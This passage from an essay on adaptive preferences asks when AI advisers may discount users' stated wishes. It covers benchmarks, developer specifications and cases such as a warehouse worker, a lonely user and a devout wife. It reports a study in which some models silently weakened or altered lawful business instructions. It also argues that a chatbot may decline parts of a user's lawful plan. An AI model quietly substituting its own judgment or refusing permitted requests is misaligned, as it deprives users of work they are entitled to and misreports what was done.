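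OpenAI also says it doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The worry is sound, but OpenAI already does some of this when it decides which requests should prompt a question. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck. OpenAI also admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

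### Three views of what an adviser should do

The most cautious view is that an AI should defer to the user within limits. *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, offers what it calls very tentative draft wording for a developer's rules. Under this draft, the AI advises but does not decide. It can point out options the user hasn't considered, flag biases that anyone in her position might have, and say when it disagrees. It should then help her anyway, unless that would break its rules against causing harm. Forethought compared this ideal with answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and found that the chatbots often began detailed analysis without asking whether the user had framed the decision well.

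Forethought suggests that an AI should consider whether the user would thank it for challenging her framing, now or in hindsight, and should hold back if she would find the challenge frustrating. This rule works for someone who has overlooked an option. But the more completely a person has adapted, the less likely she is to thank anyone for questioning her, so the rule keeps the AI quiet in the cases that worried Nussbaum most. Forethought could reply that high stakes still justify speaking up, and that missing an occasional case is better than lecturing everyone.

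Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, wants a more active adviser. He imagines a personalized system with two models of its user, one as she is and one as she hopes to become. It draws on interviews, and perhaps also on her purchases and online activity, and gives the advice most likely to narrow the gap between the two. If her hopes change, the adviser can follow them or hold her to the values she started with, a choice Lang calls the Anchoring Problem. Following them might mean going along with a lapse, but holding her to old values might stop her from growing.

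Lang proposes "co-reasoning", in which an AI adviser notices when a person's words, hopes and actions don't match and asks her about it. She might be giving up because the goal is hard, or she might have changed her mind. The adviser has more authority than an assistant that only agrees, but it doesn't decide for her. It shouldn't accept a radical change of direction without a radical reason, such as an experience that transformed her.

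The proposal deals well with someone like Elster's fox, because an adviser with a record of his old wish could ask him what changed. It does less for a person who never hoped for anything else. The Deferential Wife hopes to defer and does defer, so the adviser would find no gap between her hopes and her behavior. If she occasionally lost her temper with her husband, the adviser would find one and might help her close it by becoming more submissive. Caution about radical change could also work against her if she suddenly decided she wanted a job.

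In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that preventing harm is not enough and that AI systems should actively support human flourishing. They take flourishing to mean things like health, meaning, character and close relationships, though they expect the details to vary between people and cultures. They acknowledge that such a system could easily become paternalistic if it hid its values, steered users towards a few goods and called this benevolence.

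As a safeguard, they distinguish "consented guidance", in which a user authorizes the system to help her act on her higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else sets those goals for her. A person who only wants her instructions followed can choose a system that does that.

This is a good answer for someone who asks a chatbot to stop her from working every weekend. But adaptation can also affect consent. A woman who thinks her own ambitions are unimportant is unlikely to sign up for help with them, and if the system offers that help unasked, we again have to ask what authority it has to do so. Laukkonen and colleagues also want communities to be able to customize AI systems and many institutions to share oversight, so that no single company defines the good life. That would limit a developer's power over Nila, who doesn't want to marry the man her parents chose,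 but it could give more power to the elders who agree with her parents.

### A benchmark for human agency

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HUMANAGENCYBENCH*, tested how far 20 language models, since superseded, supported people's capacity to shape their own futures. They used one AI model to write 500 messages from imaginary users for each of six kinds of behaviour, and another to score the replies. Each reply started with ten points and lost some for each fault. One set of messages asked the model to make a major life decision and said that the user would act on its answer. Replies that made the decision lost points.

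Support for human agency was low to moderate, and it did not consistently improve as models became more capable. Anthropic's models did best overall, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that consistently asked clarifying questions. But Anthropic's models did worst at avoiding value manipulation. In those tests, a user stated an odd value, such as a fondness for palindromic numbers, that conflicted with an ordinary benefit such as money. For example, if a user would rather earn £30,003 than £40,000, a model would lose points for steering her towards the larger salary.

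The scores hardly changed when the researchers reworded or reordered the scoring instructions, so the measurement was stable, but its implications for adaptive preferences are less clear. People don't come to love palindromes through hardship, so the test can't show how a model treats a preference that grew out of constraint. A model that accepted every odd value without comment might score well and still reinforce a worker's belief that she doesn't deserve promotion. The clarifying questions are closer to what she needs, but those tests checked whether a model asked for missing information, not whether it examined where a preference came from.

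### Conditions for discounting a preference

The arguments about Meena, Esther and the others suggest six conditions that an AI adviser should meet before it gives a person's stated preference less weight:

1. It has evidence that constraint shaped this person's preference. Her country or religion is not enough, since flags based on an unfamiliar way of life can easily be wrong more often than right.
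2. It has tested other explanations, such as a practical obstacle, a trade-off or an unfamiliar kind of good life.
3. It can point to something the person herself values that the preference seems to damage.
4. It tells her about its doubt and the reason for it.
5. Its response leaves her able to go back. The adviser may be wrong, so, as with Mill's slavery contract, it should avoid closing off her later choices.
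6. She can dismiss the doubt and still get help. Otherwise she is in the position of Meena, who may think that next month's food depends on her answer.

These conditions apply to advice. A government that counts Sunita as deprived needs only the group evidence that Sen and Robeyns discuss, because it isn't telling her how to live.

The requirement to use the person's own values is the most controversial. Nussbaum and Khader both judge preferences partly by goods that a person may not care about, and Babbitt thinks that servility can be among someone's deepest values. If they are right, an AI that appeals only to what the user values will miss the worst cases. Friedman and Narayan would accept that. Accepting it seems reasonable for a chatbot, since it hears only one side of the story and repeats its mistakes across millions of users. A friend or a women's group with better evidence can look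 beyond the person's own values.

An adviser could also go on testing other explanations forever, since on Baber's view even a refused offer doesn't settle the matter. The adviser has to decide beforehand how many questions are enough, and one or two seems right for most conversations. Enoch would require more than constraint, because he thinks only an injustice can weaken a person's consent.

Disclosure conflicts with some current practice. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI wants its models to use what they know about a user without mentioning it where possible. This is harmless when a model remembers that a user is vegetarian, but worse when it has concluded from old conversations that she lacks confidence and adjusts its advice without telling her. However, the argument about sacred values gives a reason to keep some doubts quiet, because voicing them can insult a person and end the conversation.

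In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 clear and lawful business tasks, such as drafting payment terms or a staff policy. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or altered the instructions without saying so in 42.8% of tasks, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 29.7%. The other 13 models averaged 5.8%. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude changes, the model acknowledged in about three quarters of cases that it had substituted its own judgment. These tasks didn't involve personal preferences, but a model that softens a contract without saying so could do the same to a letter about someone's career.

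Reversibility and the freedom to refuse have critics too. A question can leave a person with lasting doubts about her marriage, so even asking one isn't fully reversible. Saying nothing can also have permanent effects, such as when a job offer is about to expire. Oshana, who accepts strong paternalism in some cases, would not always let a person refuse help. But forcing help on someone requires far better evidence than a conversation usually provides.

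### A worker who does not want promotion

Dana packs orders in a warehouse. She asks a chatbot to write to her manager and turn down a supervisor's job, because jobs like that are not for people like her. Her words hint at adaptation, but they fit other explanations as well. The chatbot could ask whether she would want the job if her hours stayed the same and the other supervisors supported her. Here is what 100 people who wrote the same message might say, with invented numbers:

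| Reason for turning the job down | People | Would then want it | Would still say no |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hours would keep her from her children | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| The other supervisors would undermine her | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| She dislikes managing people | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| She has never thought of herself as someone who could manage | 30 | 3 | 27 |

If Dana says she would want the job on those terms, the chance that she has adapted falls from 30% to 6% (3 in 50). Her problem is almost certainly the job's conditions, and the chatbot can offer to help her negotiate. If she still says no, the chance rises to 54% (27 in 50). That justifies asking another question, such as whether she has ever trained a new packer and how she found it, but comes nowhere near justifying action against her wishes.

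The chatbot should write the letter in the same reply as the question, so she doesn't have to discuss her childhood to get it. It can tell her that nothing she has written suggests she would be bad at the job. If the offer hasn't expired, it can also mention that she could ask for a few days to think. But if she wants a final refusal, it shouldn't write that she isn't interested "at this time" without telling her it added those words.

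People could reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot that asks someone why they don't want a promotion should go on to argue for it. Forethought's draft would let the chatbot disagree once and then help. Someone who shares Narayan's worries might object even to the question if the chatbot never asks ambitious people why they want to be promoted. That objection seems right about consistency, since the chatbot has just as good a reason to question a lawyer who wants to work eighty hours a week because everyone at his firm does.

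### A user who prefers a chatbot to friends

Owen moved to a new city two years ago. He talks to a chatbot every evening and says he prefers it to friends because they are tiring and let him down. He may have adapted to loneliness. If so, the chatbot is like the job site that hid the better jobs from Tess, since its pleasant company may help keep him from finding out whether he would like anyone he met. Like the people who did badly in the practice tests, he may also underestimate how much he would enjoy success. But he may simply like solitude, or find conversation exhausting because of a disability.

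The company's interest matters most here because the company earns money from the preference. A chatbot that accepts Owen's account at once does what suits its maker, and it should tell him so if the subject comes up. Developers have begun to address the problem. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes tests for emotional reliance and describes work with more than 170 mental health experts to help ChatGPT recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support. Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to give emotional support while caring that the person has other sources of it.

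Owen isn't in distress, though, so a standard warning probably wouldn't fit his situation. HumanAgencyBench would take points from a model that agreed to be his companion or failed to mention the danger of dependence, but Sturgeon and colleagues accept that someone could reasonably think such a relationship supports his agency. The chatbot would do better to start with something he has said himself. If he once mentioned missing his sister, it can remind him and offer to help him write to her. It could suggest trying a board-game club for a month, since he can stop going whenever he likes. It shouldn't pretend to miss him, or secretly make itself duller to drive him away.

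Suppose he goes to the club for two months, likes the people well enough and still prefers the chatbot. A hedonist would count his contentment in full. On an objective list theory, he may still be missing one of the best things in life. Nussbaum counts affiliation among her central capabilities but would not force him to use it. Barnes's warning also applies, because people who love socializing have often been too sure that nobody could be happy without it. The chatbot should accept his answer and stop raising the subject. The remaining risk is that the company will work to keep him using the chatbot. It can reduce that risk without questioning him by not sending him messages that invite him back.

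### A wife who asks for help in being more obedient

Hannah tells a chatbot that her church teaches wives to obey. She has been arguing with her husband about money, and she wants a daily plan for giving way to him gladly. The most urgent possibility to check is that she is asking out of fear, rather than because her preferences have adapted. The chatbot should ask what happens when she disagrees with him. It should also ask whether anyone else can read her messages, since a reply about abuse could put her in danger if he checks her phone. If he hits her when she argues, her request is a way of staying safe and gives little evidence of what she wants. Refusing to help could leave her worse off that night, so the chatbot should help her avoid a confrontation and tell her how to reach people who can protect her.

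Suppose instead that Hannah isn't afraid, has her own money and has thought about her faith for years. Philosophers would then give the chatbot conflicting advice. Friedman would probably regard her wish as autonomous, but on Stoljar's early theory it is not, because it rests on a false norm about women. Enoch would say that if injustice shaped the wish, others have less reason to help with it, which allows the chatbot to decline but doesn't require it to. Khader would want to know what Hannah hopes to gain. If she wants fewer arguments, there may be other ways to achieve that, such as a jointly agreed budget.

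A test from the cases of Asha and Chloe also helps here. If the chatbot would help a novice monk obey his abbot, or a husband give way more often to his wife, it needs a reason to treat Hannah differently. The most likely reason is that wives' obedience has a long history of injustice and monks' obedience mostly does not. The chatbot can fairly ask Hannah a question because of that history, but the history is not evidence about her.

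The chatbot can help Hannah listen patiently, choose which disagreements matter and find passages from her own tradition, perhaps including some that ask husbands to make sacrifices for their wives. It can also tell her that it thinks her views on money deserve as much weight as her husband's, and let her reply. It has better grounds to refuse if the plan includes handing over her wages, closing her bank account or no longer seeing her sister, because those steps would make it harder for her to change her mind. It should tell her which parts of the plan it has left out and why. Some people would object that this still helps a woman subordinate herself, and others would call it an intrusion into a religious marriage. If she reads the chatbot's reasons and still wants to close the account, she can do so without its help.
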